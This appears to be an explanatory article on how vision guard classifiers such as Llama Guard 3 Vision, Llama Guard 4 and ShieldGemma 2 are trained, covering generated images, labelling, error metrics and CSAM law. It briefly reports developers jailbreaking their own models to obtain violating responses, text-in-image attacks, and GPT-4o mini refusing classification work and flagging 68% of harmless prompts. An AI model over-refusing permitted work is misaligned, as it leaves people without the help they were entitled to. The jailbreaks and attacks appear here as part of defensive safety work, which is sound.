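# Generated Images and Multimodal Examples in the Training of Vision Guard Classifiers

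## What is a vision guard classifier, and what does it learn from?

A guard model labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Companies run guard models beside chatbots and image generators as a second check, because the main system's safety training sometimes fails. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the guard models of the time and found that most accepted only text, although the assistants they protected had begun to accept images. A vision guard classifier is a guard model that accepts images, alone or with text.

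Meta released two of the best-known vision guard classifiers, Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025. Google released a third, ShieldGemma 2, in 2025. Both developers started from a general vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and trained it further on labelled examples of safe and unsafe content. What each classifier flags therefore depends heavily on which images those examples contain, who wrote the text around them, and who or what decided the labels.

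### Where the classifier sits

A guard model can work as an input filter, which checks what the user sends to an assistant, or as an output filter, which checks the assistant's answer before the user sees it. *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta's documentation page for Llama Guard 4, describes the trade-off. An input filter stops an unsafe request before the assistant answers. An output filter gives the assistant the chance to handle an unsafe request well, for instance by refusing, and blocks the answer only if it is itself unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta gives no figures and warns that other users may see different results.

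The classifier can also screen an image generator's pictures before delivery. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends ShieldGemma 2 for this and for screening images sent to a vision-language model. *ProGuard* (2025) defines a guard broadly enough to cover all of these uses. The guard takes the query sent to another model and, optionally, that model's response, and labels each safe or unsafe under a given list of harms. A few developers build the check into the assistant instead. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes two such models from the Korean institute ETRI, in which a small classifier sorts the image into safety categories while the assistant answers the question.

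Prompt classification means judging what the user sent, including any image, and response classification means judging the assistant's answer, with the user's message as context. The two can give opposite results for the same exchange. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation page for a newer vision guard classifier, pairs a photograph with the question "How can I steal money from here?" If the assistant declines to help, the classifier should label the user's message unsafe and the response safe. If the assistant offers a plan for the theft, the classifier should label both unsafe.

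A classifier may also be much better at one task than the other, so *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) keeps the two sets of scores separate. On Meta's internal test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 62% of harmful prompts but 92% of harmful responses. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. If a user sends a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", whether the request is safe depends on which object the user means, and the classifier may be unable to determine that. The response usually makes it clear, so they recommend response classification for such cases.

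### Two designs

ShieldGemma 2 checks one image against one policy at a time. Its standard prompt contains the policy text, followed by the question "Does the image violate the above policy?", and its output is a score based on the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Google supplies three default policies, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence or gore. Checking an image against all three takes three runs. The set-up does not accommodate conversations, and *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) puts sequences of mixed text and images outside the model's scope.

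The Llama Guard models classify conversations that contain images. Their input consists of a numbered list of unsafe categories, an instruction to classify either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and a description of the output format. They output "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts one image per prompt, while Llama Guard 4 accepts several.

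The wording of the policies reflects this difference. Google's policies begin "The image shall not contain". Meta's hazard definitions, which follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, describe responses, such as those that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent crimes. Chi and colleagues state that Llama Guard 3 Vision is not meant to be an image safety classifier. So that model isn't intended for judging a gory photograph without a conversation, and ShieldGemma 2 isn't intended for judging a criminal question about an innocent photograph.

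Some newer guards cover both jobs. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) trains a single model on three kinds of input. The model receives only the image when judging the image, the image and the user's request when judging the request, and the image, request and assistant's answer when judging the answer. A separate instruction specifies which one to judge, so the same image can appear in training with three different labels without contradiction.

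### One training example, taken apart

A full training example for a conversation classifier has five parts: an image, the user's text, the assistant's response, the policy text and the label. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's format, which is typical. The input contains the user's prompt, with an optional image and an optional response, and the output contains the safety labels and, if anything is unsafe, the categories violated. An example for an image-only classifier has just an image, a policy and a label.

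Any of the five parts can come from a person or a model, and developers freely mix the two. Even the policy text can come from a model. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a guard that answers yes-or-no questions about content, describes using a language model to write roughly 2,000 phrasings of the questions for its image data.

| Part | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph from the web or an approved archive | The output of an image-generation model |
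| User text | An annotator writes a question to go with a photograph, as in one of the set-ups of Singh and colleagues | A vision-language model writes requests for an image, as in the dataset of Wang and colleagues |
| Assistant response | An annotator could write one | A language model answers, sometimes after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat its safety training), as Chi and colleagues describe |
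| Policy text | Policy staff write definitions of each harm | A language model paraphrases or expands them, as in *Shieldstral* |
| Label | Trained annotators decide | A large model acts as automatic labeller, as for Zeng and colleagues |

A classifier trained on synthetic data was not necessarily trained on generated images. Synthetic data is any training material made by a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term in this general way. Generated images, which are made by image-generation models, are only one kind. Chi and colleagues describe the training set of Llama Guard 3 Vision as a hybrid of human-generated and synthetic data, but the synthetic material they specify is text, specifically responses from Meta's Llama models and labels that a large Llama model assigned to some of the examples. The training set of Google's ShieldGemma 2 did include generated images,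 along with natural images (photographs and other pictures not made by a generation model) from the web.

A single training example can combine material from people and models, as NVIDIA's annotation work shows. Singh and colleagues used three set-ups. In the first, a model wrote a prompt and a caption describing a suitable picture, and an annotator searched approved archives for a real image that matched. In the second, annotators received real images and wrote the prompts. In the third, they found the images and wrote the prompts. Vision-language models then produced a candidate response, and the annotator labelled the prompt, the image and the response. All the examples therefore had natural images, model-written responses and human labels, but the prompts came from a model in the first set-up and from annotators in the other two. The first set-up seemed the most efficient but was 25–30%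 slower than the second, because annotators struggled to find pictures that fitted the captions.

### Why the image alone may not settle the label

A photograph of the front of a bank is a safe example when paired with the question "What style of architecture is this?" but an unsafe one when paired with "How can I steal money from here?" Under Meta's policy, the label for a portrait of a real person also depends on the accompanying text. An assistant may describe the person's coat, but if the user asks "What makes her famous?" and the answer tries to identify her, Meta labels that response unsafe in its training data, whether or not the identification is correct.

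Harm can also arise from combining a harmless text with a harmless image. *SIUO*, one of the test sets in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), consists of pairs like this, where the combination can lead to an unsafe answer. *Shieldstral*'s training data contains separate questions about the image, the accompanying text and the two together. The combination is labelled unsafe if either part is unsafe, so a pair of safe parts is labelled safe even if together they could lead to an unsafe answer. In other cases, the instruction is innocuous and the harmful content is in the image. These include text-in-image attacks, in which the user places harmful writing inside the image.

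Generated material needs the same care. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes a dataset of image–caption pairs in which models produced an intentionally unsafe counterpart for each real pair. Its developers labelled the text and the image independently, without assuming that either was unsafe. Both parts were unsafe in 52.3% of the generated pairs, only the text in 30.5%, only the image in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%. Labelling all generated material as unsafe would therefore have mislabelled at least one part of 47.7% of the pairs. About 39% of the images would have been wrongly labelled unsafe, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned from the errors.

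The correct label for an image depends on the policy as much as the question, so a label from one dataset can be wrong under another policy. Zeng and colleagues relabelled images from UnsafeBench, a public test set with its own labels, under Google's policies. Many images that the original annotators had marked as violent, sexual or illegal did not violate Google's narrower rules. So few positive examples remained for violence and dangerous content that the team changed the measure it reported for those two categories.

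### Harmless examples that look harmful

A classifier trained only on harmful images could score perfectly in training by answering "unsafe" every time. Adding harmless images of beaches and sunsets would help little. If every knife in the training set appears in a violent scene and no harmless image contains one, the classifier can separate the two groups by detecting knives, and it will then flag ordinary kitchen scenes that contain them. The remedy is to add harmless images of knives in kitchens to the training set. Classifiers tend to err on borderline examples, which are those close to the line a policy draws, so both harmful and harmless borderline examples matter.

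Not all existing datasets include acceptable requests. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison of earlier datasets, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, which developers can use for training, contain only unsafe requests. A guard trained to classify prompts using only those requests would have no examples of acceptable ones.

*Shieldstral* addressed the problem partly by pairing an image with a question about a neighbouring category of harm that the image does not violate, so that the right answer is "no" even if the image is harmful in another way. It also added large numbers of ordinary pictures from general image-recognition datasets as safe examples. NVIDIA added harmless documents, charts and diagrams because it had been concerned about over-blocking professional material. On test sets that NVIDIA assumes to be entirely harmless, its classifier still flagged 6% of document images, compared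 with 0.1% of educational diagrams, and Singh and colleagues suggest that documents can resemble private information.

### Four ways to count errors

Papers on these classifiers often use four measures, all of which treat "unsafe" as the positive result, meaning the one the classifier is meant to detect. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful. A classifier might flag 80 of the harmful items and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

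| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
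- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful items are in the test. If the same classifier is tested on the same 100 harmful items, but with enough harmless ones added to bring the total to 10,000, recall is still 80% and the false positive rate is still 5%. But there are now 495 false alarms, so precision drops to about 14% and F1 to about 0.24. For prompt classification, Chi and colleagues report a precision of 0.891, a recall of 0.623 and a false positive rate of 0.052, which together imply that roughly two in five prompts in the test set were harmful. The share of harmful prompts sent to a public chatbot would presumably be far smaller, and precision there would be lower.

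Classifiers with similar F1 scores can also differ greatly in how often they flag harmless prompts. On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3 Vision scored an F1 of 0.733, and GPT-4o mini, a general model from OpenAI that Meta used for comparison, scored 0.643. Yet GPT-4o mini flagged 68% of the harmless prompts, against 5% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Part of that gap exists because, when GPT-4o mini refused to do the classification, Chi and colleagues counted the refusal as a verdict of "unsafe".

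When Zeng and colleagues trained ShieldGemma 2 without its special set of borderline images, precision on dangerous content fell from 95.6% to 91.8%, while recall fell only from 91.9% to 90.9%. Violence showed much the same pattern, and F1 for sexual content did not change. For dangerous content and violence, then, the borderline images mostly kept the classifier from flagging harmless pictures. The test images came from Google's own generation pipeline, so the size of the effect on photographs is unknown.

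If a classifier returns a score, as ShieldGemma 2 does, an operator can trade one kind of error for another without retraining it. Lowering the threshold at which a score counts as "unsafe" catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

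## Why generate harmful images instead of collecting them?

To train a vision guard classifier, a developer needs many images that break each policy and many others that nearly do. Such images are harder to collect than ordinary training data. Singh and colleagues, who published their account of NVIDIA's classifier in August 2026, list five obstacles:

- What counts as harmful differs between applications, so a dataset built for one may suit another poorly.
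- Each dataset divides harms into its own categories, which makes datasets difficult to combine.
- The material is objectionable, which complicates publication and obliges developers to look after their annotators.
- Images of real people, copyrighted works and regulated content may carry licence restrictions.
- Labelling requires trained judgement and costs much more per example than ordinary language annotation.

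Image generators help with some of these obstacles but barely touch others, and they add a few problems of their own.

### Rare harms and controlled variations

Suppose one web image in 10,000 shows a particular kind of violence. A developer who wants 1,000 examples would have to go through about 10 million randomly chosen images. Searching by keyword or with an existing classifier is much faster, but it mostly finds images that the search method can already detect, so it is likely to miss the unusual ones that are most useful for training a new classifier. With a generator, the developer can describe the scene and request as many versions as necessary.

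The developer can also vary one feature at a time. For example, a set of generated images might show the same street fight with no injuries, with a bruised face and with heavy bleeding. Google's policy prohibits shocking or gratuitous violence, so the last image would probably violate it and the first would not. Photographs that differ only in this way hardly exist. Because the street and the people stay the same, the classifier can't use them to tell the images apart and has to learn from the injury. Google says it designed its image generation for ShieldGemma 2 to provide this kind of control, so that it could balance the diversity and severity of the examples.

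Generation also helps with the first two obstacles, because developers can write the requests to match their own policies. Google's generated test set has about 500 images per policy. In that set, 39% of the images violated the policy on sexual content, 67% the one on dangerous content and 32% the one on violence. The relabelled UnsafeBench images included very few violations of the policies on dangerous content and violence.

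NVIDIA nevertheless relied mainly on natural images. Singh and colleagues recommend synthetic data for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce, but they used it mainly for refusals and jailbreaks. They also say that the generated images in older datasets are often blurry. NVIDIA's classifier judges conversations, so it could learn many harms from harmful questions about ordinary photographs, whereas ShieldGemma 2 judges the image alone, so every unsafe example needs an image that violates the policy.

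### Licences

A photograph can involve the rights of both the photographer and the people in it, and permission to use it for training may not include permission to publish it in a dataset. NVIDIA dealt with this by taking images from a few approved sources. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these sources may overrepresent certain styles, regions, demographic groups and everyday settings. They warn that this, together with inconsistent labels, could make the classifier over-block some communities and miss harms in less familiar settings. NVIDIA also withheld some of its training and test data for licensing and privacy reasons, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the work.

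A generated picture of an invented person requires no photographer's licence and no subject's consent. It may still resemble a real person or a protected character, and the generator's terms of use may restrict what the developer does with it. Generation is also less useful when the harm depends on showing a real person or an existing character. Meta's policy, for instance, covers attempts to identify real people and violations of intellectual property, and an invented face or cartoon character is a poor substitute in those cases.

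### The people who label the images

Generating an image saves the work of finding it, but a person or a model still has to label it. At NVIDIA, one annotator labelled each example, a quality check followed, and auditors reviewed a random 10%, so several people could see the same disturbing image.

Content moderators' experience suggests that this work can do serious harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that reviewing violent and sexual material had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't establish how common such injuries are, and moderators may see far more of this material than annotators on a short project. But labelling for AI safety has led to similar complaints. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya at the outsourcing company Sama had read graphic descriptions of sexual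 abuse and violence to label text for OpenAI, and that one described recurring visions afterwards.

Developers can reduce annotators' exposure to harmful images by using an automatic labeller for most images and asking people to check only a sample or the uncertain cases. They can also show images blurred or in greyscale at first, limit the hours spent on the worst categories and offer counselling. Meta used a large Llama model for some of its labels, as Chi and colleagues describe, while Google had people label images and look for cases that the model missed. Singh and colleagues mention annotator welfare as a requirement, but they don't describe what NVIDIA did to meet it. They also list fatigue among the things that can affect labels, so developers have a practical as well as an ethical reason to limit exposure.

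Generated images may be easier to look at because no real person was hurt, though a realistic picture of a mutilated body can presumably still be distressing. The clearer benefit is that annotators don't have to search the web for such images and risk finding much worse ones.

### When the generator does not draw what the prompt asks for

Commercial image generators refuse many requests for gore, sexual content and other harmful material. A refusal leaves the developer with one fewer example, but a softened image is a greater problem because the developer may label it incorrectly. For example, a generator asked for a bleeding stabbing victim may return a person lying on the ground with no visible wound. If the developer takes the label from the prompt, this picture enters the training set as an example of gore.

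Suppose that 1,000 requests for gore produce 300 refusals, 500 accurate images and 200 softened ones. If the developer labels all the finished images as unsafe, 200 of the 700 labels, or 29%, will be wrong. All of these errors mark acceptable images as unsafe, so they won't cancel out. Many of the mislabeled images will also be close to the policy line, so the classifier will learn a stricter policy than the written one and flag more harmless pictures. If refusals are most common for the most severe requests, the training set will also contain few examples of the worst violence.

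In the ShieldCLIP dataset, about 37% of the generated pairs with an unsafe caption had a safe image, which gives some idea of how often such labels could be wrong. Softening may account for only some of these mismatches, since a generator can also misinterpret a request or draw it badly.

The remedy is to label the finished image and treat the prompt only as a clue. Google says it analyzed image attributes and checked label quality when building its internal test set, but the model card includes no figures for refusals or softened images. A developer can also use a generator with fewer restrictions, such as an internal or openly available model. This should reduce refusals, but a generator trained on little violent material may still draw violence poorly.

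Automatic labellers can also refuse. Chi and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", but only when comparing models. If a developer applied the same rule to training labels, harmless images that looked alarming enough to cause a refusal would be labelled unsafe.

### Child sexual abuse material

For some harms, a developer may have no lawful way to obtain examples. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the hardest case, and Google filtered it out of ShieldGemma 2's training data. The model's policy on sexual content describes explicit sexual acts and does not mention age. ShieldGemma 2 might still flag an abuse image because of the sexual act, but the model card reports no test of this. The operator also couldn't tell from the score whether the image was legal pornography or evidence of a crime.

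Meta's taxonomy includes child sexual exploitation. Chi and colleagues write that their pairs of prompts and images span all the hazard categories, but they don't say which images they used for this one. They may not have needed illegal pictures, because Meta defines the category by what the assistant's response contains or encourages, so an ordinary photograph followed by a response that encourages abuse would qualify. The team also reused text-only examples and attached dummy images to them. This category had the lowest F1 for response classification of Meta's 13 categories, at 0.698, and Chi and colleagues don't give a reason. NVIDIA's taxonomy also has a category for sexual content involving minors, and Singh and colleagues don't explain how they handled images for it.

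Generating images doesn't avoid the legal problem. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing abuse images is illegal in the UK even if AI produced them. US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2256) covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor. The EU's Directive 2011/93 covers realistic images of children, but its recitals allow member states to provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes, so a detector builder's legal position depends partly on the country.

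US law is slightly less restrictive for online services that find this material on their own platforms. They must report it, and the REPORT Act of 2024 allows them to keep what they have reported for more than a year to reduce online child exploitation. The Act does not mention training classifiers.

These laws can apply even to contractors collecting images for a safety project. According to the same *Time* report, Sama delivered about 1,400 sexual and violent images to OpenAI in a pilot project and had categorised some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI told the magazine that it had never wanted images in that category, blamed a miscommunication and said that it had not opened them.

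### Authorised testing in the UK

The UK recently created a legal route to authorised testing, though it is aimed at image generators. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explained that the law either prevented companies from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2025), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, noted that testers could commit an offence if a test inadvertently produced a criminal image.

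Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to create defences for authorised testers. Before anyone is protected, the minister must make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorise the testers. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers.

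The Act defines the permitted activity as testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so. A guard classifier doesn't create images, so testing one on abuse images doesn't clearly qualify, and neither does assembling a training set. The definition also includes activities "in connection with" a test, so an authorised tester might be able to run a classifier on a generator's output. The Act doesn't specify whether the tester could keep that output as training data, but the conditions attached to the authorisation might.

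An older defence may be more relevant to detectors. Under section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978, a person who made an abuse image is not guilty if they prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company relying on this defence would have to be confident that it could persuade a court its training set was necessary.

Adapting an image generator to produce the examples would create a further risk. Section 72 of the 2026 Act makes it an offence to make or adapt a tool for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still marks the section as not in force. It has a defence for acts done to prevent or detect crime, but the defence covers the tool and not the images it produces.

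British regulation is increasing the demand for detectors. UK border officers can scan a device for files that match a police database of millions of known abuse images, but the scan can't find images that aren't in the database, such as newly generated ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that final rules from the regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse images in publicly shared content from February 2027, if Parliament approves.

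Matching known files won't be enough to meet that requirement, so platforms will also need a classifier. One option is to train two classifiers on lawful images, one to recognise sexual content and the other to estimate whether a person looks like a child, and to flag images where both apply. Checking how well this works on actual abuse images would still require lawful access to them.

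## Where did Meta get the images for Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4?

Meta doesn't say in its papers or documentation where the images came from. Chi and colleagues explain who or what wrote the prompts, responses and labels for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and they identify only responses and labels as synthetic. They don't say whether the images were photographs, drawings or generated images. Meta published even less about Llama Guard 4. The best clue is that Meta tells developers in its usage instructions that neither classifier supports generated images.

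### How Meta built the examples for Llama Guard 3 Vision

The 2024 work began with prompts that people wrote, each paired with an image. For example, a picture of a locked bicycle outside a shop might come with the question "How do I take this without anyone noticing?" Meta's in-house Llama models then wrote harmless and violating responses. A Llama model would normally refuse to help a thief, so the team used jailbreaks to get the violating ones. A person or Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model at the time, labelled each example.

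The bicycle photograph and question could be used in three training examples. On their own, they form an example for prompt classification, labelled unsafe. Adding a refusal makes a safe example for response classification, and adding instructions for the theft makes an unsafe one. This may be why Meta had more response examples than prompt examples, though Chi and colleagues don't say how many responses they collected for each prompt.

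When the same photograph appears with both a safe and an unsafe response, the classifier can tell the two apart only by their text. If Meta built most of its response examples this way, training on them would have done little to teach the classifier what harmful images look like. That would fit Chi and colleagues' later finding, from a test with altered pixels, that response classification relies mainly on the response.

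The public version of Llama 3.1 405B, the automatic labeller, accepts only text. Chi and colleagues don't say whether they gave it a description of each image, used an internal version that accepts images, or had it judge the text alone. The text might be enough for the bicycle example, but the labeller would need to know what the picture shows to judge "how do I buy this". They also don't report what share of the labels came from the model or how often it agreed with human annotators.

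### What the published numbers count

The final dataset had 22,500 prompt-image pairs for prompt classification and 40,034 examples with a prompt, response and image for response classification. These 62,534 examples could contain far fewer different images, since one image can appear in several examples.

Chi and colleagues also give no counts by hazard category. If all 22,500 prompt examples were unsafe and Meta had divided them equally among its 13 categories, each category would have about 1,730. The real average must be lower, because the classifier needed safe examples too.

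Meta also doesn't say how many of the images were harmful in themselves. As with child sexual exploitation, an example can belong to a hazard category even if its image is harmless. An elections example could pair a photograph of a polling station with a response that gives the wrong voting date. In principle, Meta could have covered every category without any violent or sexual images, though it probably included some.

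Chi and colleagues write only of "human-created prompts paired with corresponding images", so the images could have come from licensed archives, research datasets, the web or the annotators' own cameras. The phrase doesn't rule out generated images either, because "human-created" describes only the prompts. It also leaves unclear whether annotators wrote questions about images they were given or someone looked for images to match finished questions. NVIDIA's annotators did both. The order affects the dataset, because starting with images limits the questions to what the collection shows, while starting with questions favours scenes that are easy to find.

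### Dummy images

Meta made some of the examples by attaching dummy images to text-only examples from the training set of Llama Guard 3, its earlier text classifier. A dummy image is a placeholder that carries no information about the conversation, such as a plain grey or black square. Chi and colleagues don't describe the ones they used.

Meta says it added this data to improve the model's performance and robustness, but doesn't report whether it did. The data probably helped by covering a wider range of harms. Meta already had a large stock of labelled conversations about crime, hate and self-harm, and adding a placeholder image let it train the new classifier on them in the same format as the image examples. These conversations could also teach the classifier that a conversation may be unsafe even when the image contributes nothing.

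If most of the dummy images accompanied unsafe conversations, the classifier could learn to treat a blank picture as a sign that the conversation is unsafe. Including safe conversations with dummy images would prevent this, but Chi and colleagues don't report the ratio of safe to unsafe ones.

The dummy images also make the dataset's size harder to interpret. Chi and colleagues mention them just before giving the size of the "final dataset", so the totals probably include them. If 10,000 of the 22,500 prompt examples had dummy images, for instance, only 12,500 would have real pictures, though the true number could be higher or lower.

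The text-only examples were also partly synthetic. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, its documentation page for the text classifier, the English data used prompts from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Llama 2 and Llama 3 wrote the responses. Meta added human and synthetic data to cover other languages and the use of tools such as web search. To reduce false positives, it also collected harmless multilingual prompts that language models tend to refuse. Chi and colleagues don't say which parts they reused, but the English examples are the most likely candidates because Llama Guard 3 Vision is optimised for English.

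### Dropping and shuffling categories

During training, Meta varied the list of unsafe categories that accompanies each conversation. This gave the classifier more varied examples without new images.

One change was to drop a random number of categories that the example did not violate. The bicycle theft violates only the category for non-violent crimes, so Meta could remove any combination of the other 12, which allows 4,096 different lists for this one example. Chi and colleagues say this was meant to teach the classifier to consider only the categories it is given. Operators can therefore adapt the list to their own service. The model's documentation page, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, includes code for excluding categories or supplying new ones, so a medical service could remove the category for specialised advice.

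As Chi and colleagues describe it, the method never removes a category that the example violates, so the correct answer never changes. The training data would therefore never include the bicycle theft labelled safe under a policy that doesn't cover theft. A developer could create such examples by deleting the violated category and changing the label to "safe". Without them, the classifier may still flag content after an operator removes the category it violates, perhaps under a neighbouring category.

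Meta also shuffled the category numbers. Non-violent crimes are normally S2, but in one training example they might be S9, and the correct output would be "unsafe" followed by S9. Memorising "theft means S2" would produce the wrong answer here, so the classifier had to learn to use the numbers in the list.

### Photographs of real people

Meta counts any response that tries to name a real person in a photograph as a privacy violation, even if the name is wrong. This makes the rule easier to apply, because the classifier only has to detect the attempt and doesn't have to recognise the person.

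The rule is broader than the privacy category it belongs to. Chi and colleagues define privacy violations as responses containing sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security. A film star's name is public, but under the rule a response that names the star from a photograph is unsafe. The rule also covers recognition "through any visual clue", which taken literally would include a footballer's shirt number or a name badge, so an assistant that read out the badge could break the rule.

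Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the usage page for Llama Guard 4, offers longer category descriptions that operators can paste into the classifier's instructions. The privacy description refers to information about "private individuals", which seems to leave out celebrities. An operator who uses it would give the classifier a narrower policy than the one used to label Llama Guard 3 Vision's training data. Meta doesn't report how either classifier behaves under the narrower policy.

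Chi and colleagues specify that the response is unsafe, but they don't say whether Meta labelled the question itself, "Do you know the person in the image?", as unsafe for prompt classification. The question could arguably be labelled safe, since an assistant can answer it properly by declining to name anyone and describing the picture.

Chi and colleagues describe the rule as applying to "an image of a real person", so the training set presumably contained photographs of real people. Meta could have generated likenesses of celebrities instead, but ordinary photographs would have been simpler. Meta has not disclosed whether the people pictured consented or under what licence it held the images.

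### The restriction on generated images

On its usage page for Llama Guard 3, Meta warns developers that the model does not support images made with generative AI. The Llama Guard 4 page has almost the same warning. The warning was still there in March 2026, and there is no sign that Meta has lifted the restriction.

The restriction makes it more likely that the images in the dataset were mostly natural, but doesn't prove it. Meta gives no reason for the restriction. The simplest explanation is that the training and test sets contained few or no generated images, so Meta couldn't vouch for the results. But Meta could have trained on some generated images and still declined to support them, for instance because its tests were too narrow. It may also have wanted to discourage developers from using a conversation classifier to screen the output of an image generator.

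"Does not support" is also only advice. The classifier will label any picture, and its output doesn't indicate whether the picture was generated. A company that screens its own image generator's output can easily follow the advice because it knows where every picture came from. But users of a public chatbot can upload anything, and the operator often can't tell a generated image from a photograph. That operator can't fully comply unless it stops accepting images or finds a reliable way to detect generated ones.

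Developers could easily miss the warning. It does not appear in Chi and colleagues' paper or on the two models' documentation pages on Hugging Face, where most developers download the models. Those pages link to the usage instructions, but a developer can run the models without opening the link. Llama Guard 4 was downloaded about 155,000 times in one month of 2026, so missing the warning could affect many systems.

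Like Llama Guard 3 Vision, Llama Guard 4 evaluates the text and image together and is not designed to classify an image alone, according to Meta.

### What Llama Guard 4 inherited and added

Hugging Face (2025) announced Meta's release of Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025. Meta meant the new model to replace both the text classifier and the vision classifier, and trained it on a blend of data from the two. The origin of any images reused from Llama Guard 3 Vision is still unclear.

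Meta then added text in several languages, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. It also added examples with more than one image, most with two to five. These couldn't come from Llama Guard 3 Vision's training set, because that model accepted only one image per prompt.

Multi-image examples can capture harms that no single picture shows. For example, a user might send one photograph of a neighbour's front door and another of their holiday calendar, then ask, "Which week could I get in without meeting anyone?" Each picture is harmless alone, so the classifier has to connect both with the question to recognise a possible burglary.

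Meta doesn't say whether its examples required this kind of reasoning. Some may have contained several unrelated pictures, only one of which mattered. The images could also have appeared in different user turns, since the input format allows an image in any of them. Meta could have recombined images it already had or collected new ones.

The final mix had roughly three parts text-only data to one part multimodal data, meaning examples with one or more images. Meta doesn't specify whether this ratio is based on examples or tokens, the small units into which a model divides its input. The two ratios could differ a lot, because a single image can take up many tokens.

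It is also unclear whether Meta kept the old dummy images, which it no longer needed because Llama Guard 4 accepts text without an image. If Meta kept them and counted those examples as multimodal, fewer than a quarter of the examples had a real picture.

The dataset's size can't be calculated from the ratio. If Meta had reused all 62,534 examples from Llama Guard 3 Vision and based the ratio on the number of examples, the text-only part would have contained at least 187,000 examples. But "a blend" could mean that Meta used only a selection. The table lists what Meta has disclosed about each model's training data.

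| | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 22,500 for prompts and 40,034 for responses | Not disclosed |
| Images per example | One | One or more, with two to five in most of the added multi-image examples |
| Share of text-only data | Not disclosed; text-only examples received dummy images | Roughly three quarters |
| Source of the images | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
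| Generated images in training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Writer of the responses | In-house Llama models, for the image data | Not disclosed for the added examples |
| Rule on identifying people | Explained | Not mentioned |

The missing rule on identifying people is a small example of a wider problem. Llama Guard 4 probably learned the rule from the inherited examples, but operators cannot confirm this from the documentation. Meta might have relabelled those examples, left them out or outweighed them with new ones.

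### Did people label all the data?

NVIDIA's model catalogue entry for Llama Guard 4, *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, seems to contradict Meta's account. It gives the labelling method for the training data as "Human", but Llama Guard 4 inherited data from Llama Guard 3 Vision, some of which Llama 3.1 405B had labelled.

Some labels in the inherited text data also came from a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, describes how the team used Llama 3 to label generated responses for the text classifier, then cleaned the collected data with a mix of human annotation and further annotation by Llama 3.

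The two accounts could both be true if Meta reused only the examples that people had labelled, or if people relabelled the rest. Neither company mentions either possibility. NVIDIA's entry more likely describes only the data Meta added. Its line on how the data was collected reads "Human-annotated multilingual data and multi-image training data", which matches the two additions and leaves out the older datasets. Further down, the entry reproduces Meta's statement about the inherited data.

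NVIDIA didn't build Llama Guard 4 and lists the test data as undisclosed, so it may have known little more than the public did. Meta's description of the earlier datasets is better evidence, and it suggests that Llama Guard 4 learned from a mixture of human and automatic labels, in unknown proportions. This matters most for the images, because Llama 3.1 405B may never have received them, and any errors it made about them could have passed into Llama Guard 4.

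### Has Meta released a successor?

Meta does not appear to have released a newer guard model by early October 2026. In March, its usage page still described Llama Guard 4 as its latest. In August, The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reported on tests in which the French company Mistral compared its new guard with others. The Meta model in those tests was still Llama Guard 4. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, since researchers often compare against older models, but Meta's own releases also suggest that Llama Guard 4 is its latest guard.

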